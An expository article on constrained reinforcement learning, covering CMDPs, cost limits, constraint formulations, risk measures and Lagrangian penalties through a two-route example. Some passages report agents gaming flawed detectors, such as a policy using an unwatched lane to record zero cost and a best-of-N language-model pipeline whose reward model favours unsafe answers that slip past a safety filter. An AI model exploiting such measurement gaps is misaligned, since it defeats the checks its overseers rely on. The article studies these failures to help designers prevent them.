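# Constrained reinforcement learning: keeping agents out of forbidden states, and what it costs

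## Agents, rewards and constraints: the basic problem

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses a sequence of actions, learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, usually a measure of harm, under a stated limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the reward. The agent tries actions, receives a number for each, and gradually comes to favour those that scored well. That is fine in a video game, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where it is not, including robot arms that can be ruined by a single use of too much torque, cars that have to keep a minimum distance, and drug treatments with a maximum dose.

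The mathematics is much older than the training methods. Operations researchers developed the underlying model of step-by-step decisions in the 1950s, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the version with constraints.

### The agent and its reward

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of that move, and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

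A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. A policy of this kind is stationary: it looks at the current state and keeps no memory. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, the sum of rewards along the way:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is short for $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, the reward for the move at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. If every episode ends after a few steps, one can add up the rewards without discounting.

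In a toy problem invented for illustration, an agent at a fork chooses between two routes. The short route earns 10 but passes once through a forbidden state, which the designer wants the agent to enter rarely or never. The long route avoids that state but earns only 6, with the difference representing extra time and fuel. The episode then ends and the agent returns to the fork. Episodes are short, so rewards are not discounted. If the agent takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected return is $10p+6(1-p)=6+4p$.

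Training algorithms need to know more than the total. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same thing when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. Their difference is the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's own average behaviour in that state. An agent that flips a fair coin at the fork has a value of 8 there. The short route has an action-value of 10 and so an advantage of +2; the long route has an advantage of −2. Advantages are useful because they give the exact gain from switching policies. Achiam and colleagues start from this identity, which goes back to earlier work by Kakade and Langford:

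$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$. So the gain is the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. At the fork, switching from the coin flip to always taking the short route collects an advantage of +2 every time, and the return does go from 8 to 10. (With one decision per episode and no discounting, the factor in front drops out.)

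### Why designers want a second signal

In the toy problem, the best policy is always to take the harmful short route, because the agent is rewarded for arriving and the reward has no term for what it passes through on the way. The optimisation is working correctly, so a more capable learner would find the same policy sooner.

Achiam and colleagues describe a less artificial case, a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a new product by trial and error. If the arm is free to try any behaviour, it may damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each bad event, which is enough in some cases and fails in others. Achiam and colleagues argue that in many applications it is easier to write down a reward and a constraint than to design a single reward that produces the right behaviour.

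Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If he is right, constraints are unnecessary and give up the simplicity of a single objective. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this view with the case for constraints, using examples such as a government that wants to slow a virus and keep the economy going, or a car that has to be safe, quick and comfortable. The toy problem below shows mathematically whether constraints can express anything that a single reward cannot.

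### Costs and limits

The second signal is the cost, a function $C(s,a,s')$ that has the same form as the reward but a separate account. Adding one or more costs to an MDP, each with a cost limit $d_i$, gives a constrained MDP, or CMDP. With $C_{i,t}$ for the amount of the $i$-th cost at step $t$, the expected cost of a policy is

$$J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[C_{i,0}+\gamma C_{i,1}+\gamma^2 C_{i,2}+\cdots\right],$$

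a policy is feasible if $J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i$ for every $i$, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest $J(\pi)$. Costs have value and advantage functions too, with $C_i$ in place of $R$.

For forbidden states, the natural cost is 1 when the agent is in one and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, $J_C$ is then the expected number of visits per episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers this and six other ways to state a constraint. In the toy problem, the limit is an average of 0.25 visits per episode. The long route avoids the forbidden state, so a feasible policy exists. If both routes crossed it, every policy would have a cost of at least 1 and the problem would have no solution.

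### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

A CMDP looks awkward to solve, because the return depends on the policy in a tangled way: changing an action in one state changes which states come later. The way out is to change the unknown. Take as the variable the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action:

$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\left[q_0(s,a)+\gamma\,q_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 q_2(s,a)+\cdots\right]$$

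Here $q_t(s,a)$ is the chance that step $t$ finds the agent in $s$ and choosing $a$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares add up to 1. Write $r(s,a)$ and $c(s,a)$ for the average reward and cost of taking $a$ in $s$. Then

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Return and cost are both weighted sums of visits, so they are linear in $x$ and one can ignore the order of the visits.

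Not every list of shares is achievable, of course. An agent can only leave a state as often as it gets there. For every state $s$ the shares must satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$, and the right side adds up the contributions to that time from episodes that start in $s$ and from the agent moving in from elsewhere. These equations are linear too, so the problem is to maximise a linear function of $x$ subject to linear equations, the linear inequality $J_C\le d$, and $x\ge 0$. This is a linear program, which reliable solvers have been able to handle for decades. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it has 10,000 unknowns, 1,000 equations and one extra inequality per cost.

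The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is easy to forget. Kushwaha and colleagues define $x$ as above but leave the factor out of their program. Anyone who copied the program with $\gamma=0.99$ would allow 100 times the intended cost.

Once a solver has found the best $x$, the policy is $\pi(a|s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the same formula and notes that the policy can choose any action in states the agent never reaches.

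The division also explains why some stationary policy is optimal in a finite CMDP with a feasible policy, though it may have to randomise. People usually cite Altman's book for this result. Altman had shown the optimality of stationary policies for countably many states in an earlier paper, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*. Dividing any policy's occupancy measure as above gives a memoryless policy, even if the original policy remembers its entire past. The flow equations have exactly one solution for a given memoryless policy, and the original occupancy measure satisfies them, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure. Return and cost depend only on that measure, so memory gives no advantage, at least when the limit applies to an average.

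An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one action per state with certainty, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to randomise. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) that with $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one constraint, such a policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

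All of this assumes a known transition rule $P$ and a list of states short enough to write out. Neither condition holds for a robot with continuous joint angles, and Achiam and colleagues call the exact solution intractable in that case. Training methods are designed to approximate the linear program's solution when the program itself can't be written down.

### The two-route problem, solved

For short episodes without discounting, the occupancy measure is simpler. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) defines it as the plain probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$. At the fork there are two such numbers, $x_{\text{short}}$ and $x_{\text{long}}$. The flow equations make the forbidden state exactly as busy as the short route, so its expected number of visits is $x_{\text{short}}$. The program is:

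$$\max\; 10\,x_{\text{short}}+6\,x_{\text{long}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{\text{short}}+x_{\text{long}}=1,\quad x_{\text{short}}\le 0.25,\quad x_{\text{short}},x_{\text{long}}\ge 0$$

Each unit shifted from the long route to the short route adds 4 to the return, so the best policy raises $x_{\text{short}}$ to its limit of 0.25. It takes the short route a quarter of the time and earns $0.25\times10+0.75\times6=7$. The best return is 10 without the constraint and 6 under a total ban. The constraint, which allows a visit in one episode out of four, therefore lowers the return by 3, compared with 4 for a total ban.

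For any limit $d$ between 0 and 1, the best return is $6+4d$. The slope, 4, is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the rate at which the best return rises as the limit increases. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 adds 0.04 to the best return. Above $d=1$ the limit no longer binds and the multiplier is zero.

That the best policy uses the limit to the last drop is no accident of the numbers. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for finite discounted CMDPs in which every unconstrained best policy breaks the limit. Their argument works by blending. Suppose someone proposes the short route 10% of the time, which costs 0.1 and earns 6.4. Blend that policy with "always short", giving the latter a weight of one sixth. The cost rises to exactly 0.25 and the return to 7, so the proposal was not optimal. The same blend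 is available whenever a policy leaves some of the limit unused. For a designer, this means that a limit of 0.25 is in practice a request for 0.25, and it is unwise to write in a generous figure on the assumption that the agent will stay well below it. (With neural networks the theorem carries over only if the network can represent the optimal policy, as Fan and colleagues point out.)

The solution also bears on Sutton's hypothesis. Under any single reward, either one route is strictly better and the best policy always takes it, or the routes tie and every mixture is equally good. No single reward therefore makes the one-quarter mixture uniquely optimal. This is a small example of the argument in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that a CMDP is not in general an ordinary MDP on the same states and actions. One objection is that nobody wants a machine to make safety decisions at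 random, and the post concedes that randomising is hard to defend where people ask for accountability or reproducible behaviour. But requiring a deterministic policy leaves only the long route at the fork, for a return of 6. In large problems, merely checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

With a limit on the average, the best action at the fork can also depend on what happens in other episodes. Suppose half of all episodes start at a different place with no forbidden state in reach. The limit of 0.25 still applies to the average over all episodes, and the safe episodes lower that average, so the agent may now take the short route in half of the episodes that start at the fork. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every start.

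### Three promises

"The agent respects the limit" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always distinguish between them. For instance, Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of the field as satisfying constraints "during training and deployment", but many of the algorithms they survey do not guarantee this during training.

The weakest guarantee covers only the final policy, requiring $J_C(\pi_{\text{final}})\le d$ when training ends. It doesn't limit what the agent does during training. Suppose an untrained agent at the fork starts by choosing routes at random, and its share of short routes falls steadily from a half to a quarter over 1,000 episodes. It ends up with the optimal policy, but it enters the forbidden state about 375 times during training, where the limit would have allowed 250.

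In a simulator those extra visits harm nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world, because human behaviour in particular is hard to simulate. They consider some errors there unacceptable even while the agent explores. The limit must then hold throughout training: $J_C(\pi_k)\le d$ for every policy $\pi_k$ that the agent uses along the way. An agent that started with the long route and slowly raised its share of short routes from 0 to a quarter would meet this requirement, with about 125 visits in the same 1,000 episodes. Meeting it takes a feasible starting policy and updates that never exceed the limit. Constrained policy optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, aims at this, but for the version they run they prove only a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit. In their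 table of guarantees, Wachi and colleagues list the method as guaranteeing safety neither during training nor after convergence.

Both promises concern averages, and an average limit tolerates individual episodes that go over it. At the fork, one episode in four has a visit count of 1, four times the limit, and the other three have none; no single episode ever has 0.25. A promise about every episode replaces the expectation with a probability:

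$$\Pr\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le d\right]=1$$

An episode contains a whole number of visits, so if the limit must hold in every episode, any limit below 1 bans visits entirely, and the best return at the fork falls from 7 to 6. Wachi and colleagues report more generally that constraints required to hold with probability 1 usually give more safety and less reward. The every-episode limit can apply to the final policy alone or throughout training. If it applies throughout training, the agent cannot try the short route even once, so it would have to learn that the state is forbidden, and where it is, without going there.

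## Writing a ban on states as a cost and a limit

An engineer who wants to keep an agent out of certain states has to decide which states those are, what signal will detect a visit, over what period to count visits, and how many to allow. Training algorithms take these choices as given. If they are wrong, the agent may stay within the limit and still do harm, or the problem may have no solution.

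### Which states, and what detects them

The simplest way to specify the forbidden states is to list them. At the fork the list has one entry. For a delivery robot it might include stairwells, wet floors and anywhere within half a metre of a person, and the engineer will probably forget something. Any state missing from the list has a cost of zero. Suppose a third route opens at the fork, which earns 9 and crosses a field of seedlings that nobody listed. Under the limit of 0.25 visits, the best policy now takes the short route a quarter of the time and crosses the field the rest of the time, for a return of 9.25.

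Designers who can't list the forbidden states can try to learn them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses demonstrations by an agent that respects the constraints to infer a function that marks what to avoid. This works best for states the demonstrator would otherwise have entered for the reward. If the demonstrator had no reason to enter a state, its absence from the demonstrations is little reason to think it dangerous. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) instead fits a cost function to an evaluator's judgements of the agent's behaviour. The fitted function tends to overestimate the cost. The experiments simulate the evaluator with a script that has access to the true cost, so they are weak evidence about human evaluators, who get tired and disagree.

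For a listed state, the usual signal is the 0-or-1 cost from the first section, called an indicator. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend indicators because the limit can then be read as a share of time steps. In their simulated video-game arena, the agent has to stay out of lava in 99% of steps and look at a marker in 90% of them. For the marker, the indicator is flipped, so that *not* looking costs 1. It is hard to guess a sensible limit for an arbitrary cost function. They mention an earlier study in which an agent first had to be trained without constraints to find the range of its costs.

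An indicator doesn't show how close the agent is to a forbidden state, so a state one step from the cliff edge costs 0, the same as one a mile away. *AutoCost* (2023) attributes the failure of constrained methods to reach zero violations in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, to the design of the cost function. It searches automatically for an additional cost function and finds that dense signals, which vary around the hazard as well as inside it, make the agents safer. But a dense cost doesn't count visits, so a limit of 0.25 no longer means 0.25 visits. It seems wise to check the result with the plain indicator, whatever signal the agent trains on.

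### When the detector is wrong

Suppose a camera misses one visit in five, at random. Optimal policies use up their limit, so a limit of 0.25 on the measured cost results in 0.3125 real visits per episode. Lowering the limit to 0.2 corrects this.

Systematic misses are much worse. Suppose the short route has two lanes through the forbidden state and the camera covers only one. The best policy always takes the other lane, so it earns a return of 10 at a measured cost of 0 while entering the forbidden state in every episode. The camera may have been 99% accurate on data from before training, when hardly any traffic used that lane.

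The same mechanism has been documented in evolutionary search, rather than reinforcement learning. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve a system that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect designs appeared almost at once. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) explains that the simulation stored forces as numbers of limited size, so a force too large to store rolled over to zero. Designs that braked with enormous force therefore got a perfect score for low stress.

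The damage from such errors depends on how hard the rest of the system optimises. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, where the system optimises by selection, without any training. A language model writes $N$ candidate answers, a learned filter drops those that look unsafe, and a learned reward model picks the best of the rest. Suppose 1% of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than every safe candidate. With the same filter error rate, the system returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time with 100 candidates and about 99% of the time with 500.

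On 714 adversarial prompts the effect was smaller but visible. The share of returned answers that passed the filter but failed a second safety classifier rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When the experimenters used a different reward model with the same candidates and filter decisions, the share fell to 6.8%. The second classifier can also be wrong, so these are not true rates of harm. A designer therefore has to check whether the reward favours the cases a detector misses, as well as how accurate the detector is. At the fork, the uncovered lane matters because it is on the route that earns 10.

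An agent can fail to learn from a correct measurement of cost. Many training methods penalize cost and raise the penalty weight as long as the policy breaks the limit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step problem in which the policy learns from a predicted cost, and the predictor misses an unsafe action. The measured cost stays high, so the penalty weight grows without bound. The agent never improves, because no change to the policy lowers the *predicted* cost.

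### Over what period

The standard constraint discounts cost in the same way as reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both. Discounting is easier to justify when the cost is money than when it is injuries. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a visit to a forbidden state at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at step 0, and a visit at step 500 less than 0.01 times as much.

Discounting can make the constraint ineffective. If the short route is lengthened so that the agent reaches the forbidden state only at step 138, the discounted cost of the visit is $0.99^{138}\approx0.25$. The policy "always short" is then feasible, even though it is certain to enter the forbidden state.

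For episodes of bounded length, the designer can leave the discount out of the cost. Similarly, Roy and colleagues compare the limit with a plain average of the cost over all sampled steps, and keep a discount only in the function that predicts future costs, for numerical stability. A designer who uses discounted totals has to convert the limit. Spending 1% of the time in the forbidden state means 10 visits in an episode of 1,000 steps, but a discounted total of only about 1. Setting the discounted limit to 10 would allow the agent to spend about 10% of its discounted time there.

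A limit on the average cost from the start of an episode doesn't restrict how dangerous the situation may become later. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people, where the collision risk should be acceptable from that point on, however safe the trip looked at the outset. They require that after every history the agent can reach, the expected discounted cost from then on stays within a limit attached to the current state. This would close the loophole from the first section, where harmless episodes that start elsewhere let the agent take the short route half the time at the fork. A limit of 0.25 attached to the fork itself would bring that back to a quarter of the time.

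Memory can help the agent under the stricter rule, although it gives no advantage under an ordinary average limit. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state, where a risky action earns 1 and costs 1. The cost limit is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A memoryless policy must avoid the risky action and earns nothing, while a policy that remembers where it started can take the action after starting in the second state, which happens half the time. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. Gan and Mandal give an efficient algorithm for policies with memory, but it allows small violations of the limit and a small loss of reward.

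### What kind of limit

The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven formulations. Below, $F$ is the set of forbidden states, $C_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost limit, written $d_t$ where it varies with the step. To show how the formulations differ, the last column uses a variant of the invented two-route problem in which the short route spends three steps in a row in forbidden states, with every limit set to 0.25 and no discounting.

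| Constraint | Formula | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tC_t\right]\le d$ | 6.33 |
| Expected visits | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t\in F)\right]\le d$ | 6.33 |
| Probability of any visit | $\Pr\left[s_t\in F\text{ for some }t\right]\le d$ | 7 |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[C_t]\le d_t$ for every $t$ | 7 |
| Cumulative cost, with certainty | $\Pr\left[\sum_t\gamma^tC_t\le d\right]=1$ | 6 |
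| Cost at each step, with certainty | $\Pr[C_t\le d]=1$ for every $t$ | 6 |
| The same with a varying limit | $\Pr[C_t\le d_t]=1$ for every $t$ | 6 |

If the agent takes the short route with probability $p$, the expected number of visits is $3p$, so the first two constraints require $p\le1/12$. The probability of at least one visit is $p$, as is the expected cost at each of the three steps, so the next two constraints allow $p=0.25$. The last three rule out the short route.

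The expected number of visits to forbidden states is the expected cumulative cost when the cost is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. If the total cost never exceeds $d$, its average can't either, so a limit that holds with certainty implies the same limit on the expectation. Limits on each step imply a limit of $d$ on the total if they add up to no more than $d$, after discounting where it applies. A limit on the total doesn't imply the limits on each step, because a policy may take all its risk in a single step.

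The link between the probability of any visit and the expected number of visits takes one line:

$$\Pr\left[s_t\in F\text{ for some }t\right]\;\le\;\sum_t\Pr[s_t\in F]\;=\;\mathbb{E}[\text{number of visits}]$$

The first step is Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances, because the sum counts an episode with three visits three times. The second step holds because the average of a 0-or-1 indicator is the probability that it equals 1. Wachi and colleagues therefore call a limit on expected visits a conservative approximation of a limit on the probability. Every policy that meets the limit on expected visits also meets the limit on the probability, but some good policies are excluded (6.33 against 7 in the table). The argument requires undiscounted visits. On the route that reaches the forbidden state at step 138, the probability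 of a visit is 1 but the discounted expectation is 0.25.

Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on the total into limits on single steps, by keeping a running balance:

$$\eta_t=\gamma^{-t}\left(d-\sum_{k<t}\gamma^kC_k\right)$$

If costs are never negative, the total stays within $d$ exactly when $C_t\le\eta_t$ at every step. If an agent is allowed two visits per episode, without discounting, its balance $\eta_t$ is 2 at the start, 1 after the first visit and 0 after the second. Some methods for enforcing a limit in every episode use this per-step condition. It is less helpful for limits on average cost, because the limit on each step then depends on the policy the designer is still looking for.

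With an indicator cost and a limit of zero, all seven formulations are equivalent. The total cost is never negative, so if its average is zero, it must be zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. Someone who wants the agent never to enter a forbidden state can therefore use whichever formulation is easiest to work with.

### The worst episodes

A policy that averages 0.25 visits per episode might spend one step in the forbidden state in every fourth episode, or it might avoid the state in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and spend 250 steps there in the remaining one.

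| | One visit in every fourth episode | 250 visits in one episode per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of any visit | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Average of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 25 |
| Expected visits beyond the first | 0 | 0.249 |

Which policy is worse depends on the harm. If one visit wrecks the robot, the first policy is worse, and the designer should limit the probability of any visit. That limit would favour the second policy, which is worse when damage builds up with exposure, as it does with radiation.

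The measure in the third row is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which comes from finance. For an episode's total cost $D$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of worst cases, one can write it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\min_\eta\left(\eta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(D-\eta,0)\right]\right).$$

The best $\eta$ is the value at risk, the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. It marks the start of the worst cases, and the second term adds how far the cost exceeds it on average in those cases. Limiting the value at risk to $d$ means requiring $\Pr[D>d]\le\varepsilon$, which is a chance constraint.

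In the original two-route problem, the short route visits the forbidden state once. With a limit of 0.25 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the chance constraint allows the short route 10% of the time, for a return of 6.4. A policy that takes the short route with probability $p\le0.1$ has a CVaR of $10p$, so the CVaR constraint allows it only 2.5% of the time, for a return of 6.1. The limit on the average gave a return of 7.

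It is hard to estimate the worst cases, because there are few of them: the worst 1% of 1,000 sampled episodes is ten episodes. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, get around this by assuming that total cost follows a bell curve, which makes CVaR a simple function of the mean and the standard deviation. For the policy with 250 visits in one episode per thousand, that formula puts the average of the worst 0.1% at about 27 visits, and the true figure is 250. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, also use only the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$, but with an inequality that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Their constraint requires $\mu\le d$ and

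$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2.$$

Every policy that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the CVaR constraint, and every policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint satisfies the chance constraint. The safety margin is large, so at the fork the constraint allows the short route in only about 0.7% of episodes, for a return of 6.03, barely better than a total ban. In a small test by its inventors, it was the only method that reliably met the chance constraint in all three simulated environments.

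A gentler option is to limit the expected excess, $\mathbb{E}[\max(D-d,0)]$, which counts only cost above the limit. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, call this a CVaR constraint, but CVaR usually means the average of the worst cases, so results reported under that name may not be comparable. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, train an agent with the same constraint. In a simulated driving task, a version with an ordinary average limit kept its mean cost just under the limit, but many episodes went over, some to more than twice the limit. The excess constraint made such episodes rarer with relatively little loss of return. The agent trained with it also takes the limit as an input, so an operator can change the limit after training, within the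 range that training covered.

### Limits that no policy can meet

If both routes cross the forbidden state, a limit of 0.25 is obviously impossible to meet. Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm in 30% of episodes on the long route. The long route is harmless, but its measured cost is 0.3, and no policy has a lower one, so no policy can meet the limit. Or suppose the long route burns two units of fuel and the short route one, and a second limit caps average fuel at 1.5. The fuel limit requires the short route at least half the time, but the visit limit allows it at most a quarter of the time. Each limit is reasonable on its own, but no policy meets both. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) warns of conflicts between safety constraints and other design requirements, and suggests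 that learning the constraints from data may make these conflicts more likely.

The most direct way to check whether a limit is feasible is to ignore the reward and look for the policy with the lowest cost. In a small problem with known transitions, a linear program finds that minimum exactly. With several limits, the program has to look for a policy that meets all of them at once. In larger problems, the designer can train an agent on cost alone. If the agent gets under the limit, the limit is feasible. If it doesn't, the limit may be impossible or the training may have been poor.

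The main training run gives weaker hints that the limit can't be met. One is a penalty weight on cost that keeps climbing, but Roy and colleagues point out that the weight also gets very large when the agent merely takes a long time to discover the required behaviour, and the updates then become so big that they destabilise learning. The weight also climbs when the cost predictor misses an unsafe action. At every update, Tangri and Calliess compute the lowest cost that one small change to the policy could reach. If that is above the limit, the update is used to reduce the mean cost, ignoring the reward. This check covers only a single step, so the policy might still reach the limit over many steps.

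Guarantees for Lagrangian training usually assume the Slater condition, which requires that some policy meet every limit with a margin (*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, 2026). A total ban sets a limit of zero on a cost that is never negative, so a policy can at best meet the limit exactly, and guarantees that rest on this assumption don't apply.

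## When a penalty in the reward is enough

A fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward each time the agent enters a forbidden state, is simpler to use than a constraint. The designer only has to choose a number, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the result. A constraint needs a second signal, a limit, and a training method that can handle both. Whether a penalty can replace the constraint depends mostly on whether the designer wants the agent never to visit forbidden states or to visit them a certain share of the time.

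### Fixed penalties at the fork

In the invented two-route problem, the short route earns 10 and enters the forbidden state once, while the long route earns 6 and avoids it. With a penalty of 3, the short route is still worth 7, so the best policy always takes it and enters the forbidden state in every episode. With a penalty of 5, the short route is worth only 5, so the best policy never takes it. With a penalty of exactly 4, both routes are worth 6, so every mixture of them is equally good. The mixture that is best under a limit of 0.25 is then optimal, but so is always taking the short route, and where training ends up depends on the starting policy and on noise.

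The critical value of 4 is easy to find here because it is the difference between two known returns. In a large problem, the designer would have to find out how much return the agent can get with and without visiting forbidden states, which means solving much of the original problem.

The critical value also changes with the task. Suppose customers start paying for speed, which raises the short route's reward to 20. With a penalty of 5, the short route is now worth 15, so the best policy again visits the forbidden state in every episode. Under the limit of 0.25, the best policy still takes the short route a quarter of the time, for a return of $0.25\times20+0.75\times6=9.5$. The critical value has risen from 4 to 14, so raising the limit by 0.01 now adds 0.14 to the best return.

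| | Short route earns 10 | Short route earns 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | 1 visit per episode, return 10 | 1 visit, return 20 |
| Penalty of 4 | anything from 0 to 1 visit, return 6 to 10 | 1 visit, return 20 |
| Penalty of 5 | 0 visits, return 6 | 1 visit, return 20 |
| Limit of 0.25 | 0.25 visits, return 7 | 0.25 visits, return 9.5 |

The returns in the table exclude the penalty. The table describes the best policy after training, so a constraint doesn't protect an agent that finished training before the reward changed. But a designer who retrains the agent with a constraint can keep the old limit, whereas a designer using a penalty would have to work out a new one.

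### The right price and the wrong policy

There is an exact relation between the constrained problem and the problem with a penalty, or price, of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

charges the agent $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the limit and refunds $\lambda$ for each unit below. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, because the term $\lambda d$ is a constant. Write $g(\lambda)$ for the maximum. A feasible policy never pays a net charge, so its Lagrangian is at least its return, and $g(\lambda)$ can't be lower than the best constrained return. This holds for every price that isn't negative.

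At the fork, with $p$ the probability of taking the short route, $L=6+4p-\lambda(p-0.25)$. The best choice is $p=1$ when the price is below 4 and $p=0$ when it is above, which gives

$$g(\lambda)=\begin{cases}10-0.75\lambda & \text{if }\lambda\le4\\ 6+0.25\lambda & \text{if }\lambda\ge4\end{cases}$$

The value of $g$ is 7.75 at a penalty weight of 3 and 7.25 at a weight of 5. Its lowest value, at a weight of 4, is 7, which equals the best return under the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of $g$ and the best constrained return, so here it is zero.

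The duality gap is zero for any finite CMDP with a feasible policy, because the problem is a linear program in the occupancy measure and linear programs have no duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is also zero for a general class of policies, although the return isn't a concave function of the policy. For policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks, the gap is approximately zero if the parametrisation is rich enough. The paper adds that a zero gap doesn't mean the problem can always be solved.

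A reviewer's report that NeurIPS (2019) published alongside the paper notes that the theorem assumes the Slater condition. The margin that this condition requires also puts a ceiling on the price. If $J^*$ is the best constrained return and $\pi'$ is any policy with $J_C(\pi')<d$, then the right price $\lambda^*$ satisfies

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\pi')}{d-J_C(\pi')}.$$

The bound on $\lambda^*$ follows from $J^*=g(\lambda^*)\ge L(\pi',\lambda^*)$. At the fork, taking "always long" as $\pi'$ gives a bound of $(7-6)/0.25=4$, which happens to equal $\lambda^*$ exactly. A designer who has one safe policy and a rough estimate of the best achievable return can therefore bound $\lambda^*$ before training. The bound becomes useless as the safe policy's margin, 0.25 here, shrinks towards zero.

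A zero gap means that the two problems have the same optimal value, but a policy that is optimal for the penalized reward can still break the constraint. With a penalty weight of 4, "always short" has a Lagrangian of $10-4\times0.75=7$, as high as any other policy's, yet its cost is four times the limit. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best constrained policies are always among the optimal policies at the right penalty weight, but there may be many others.

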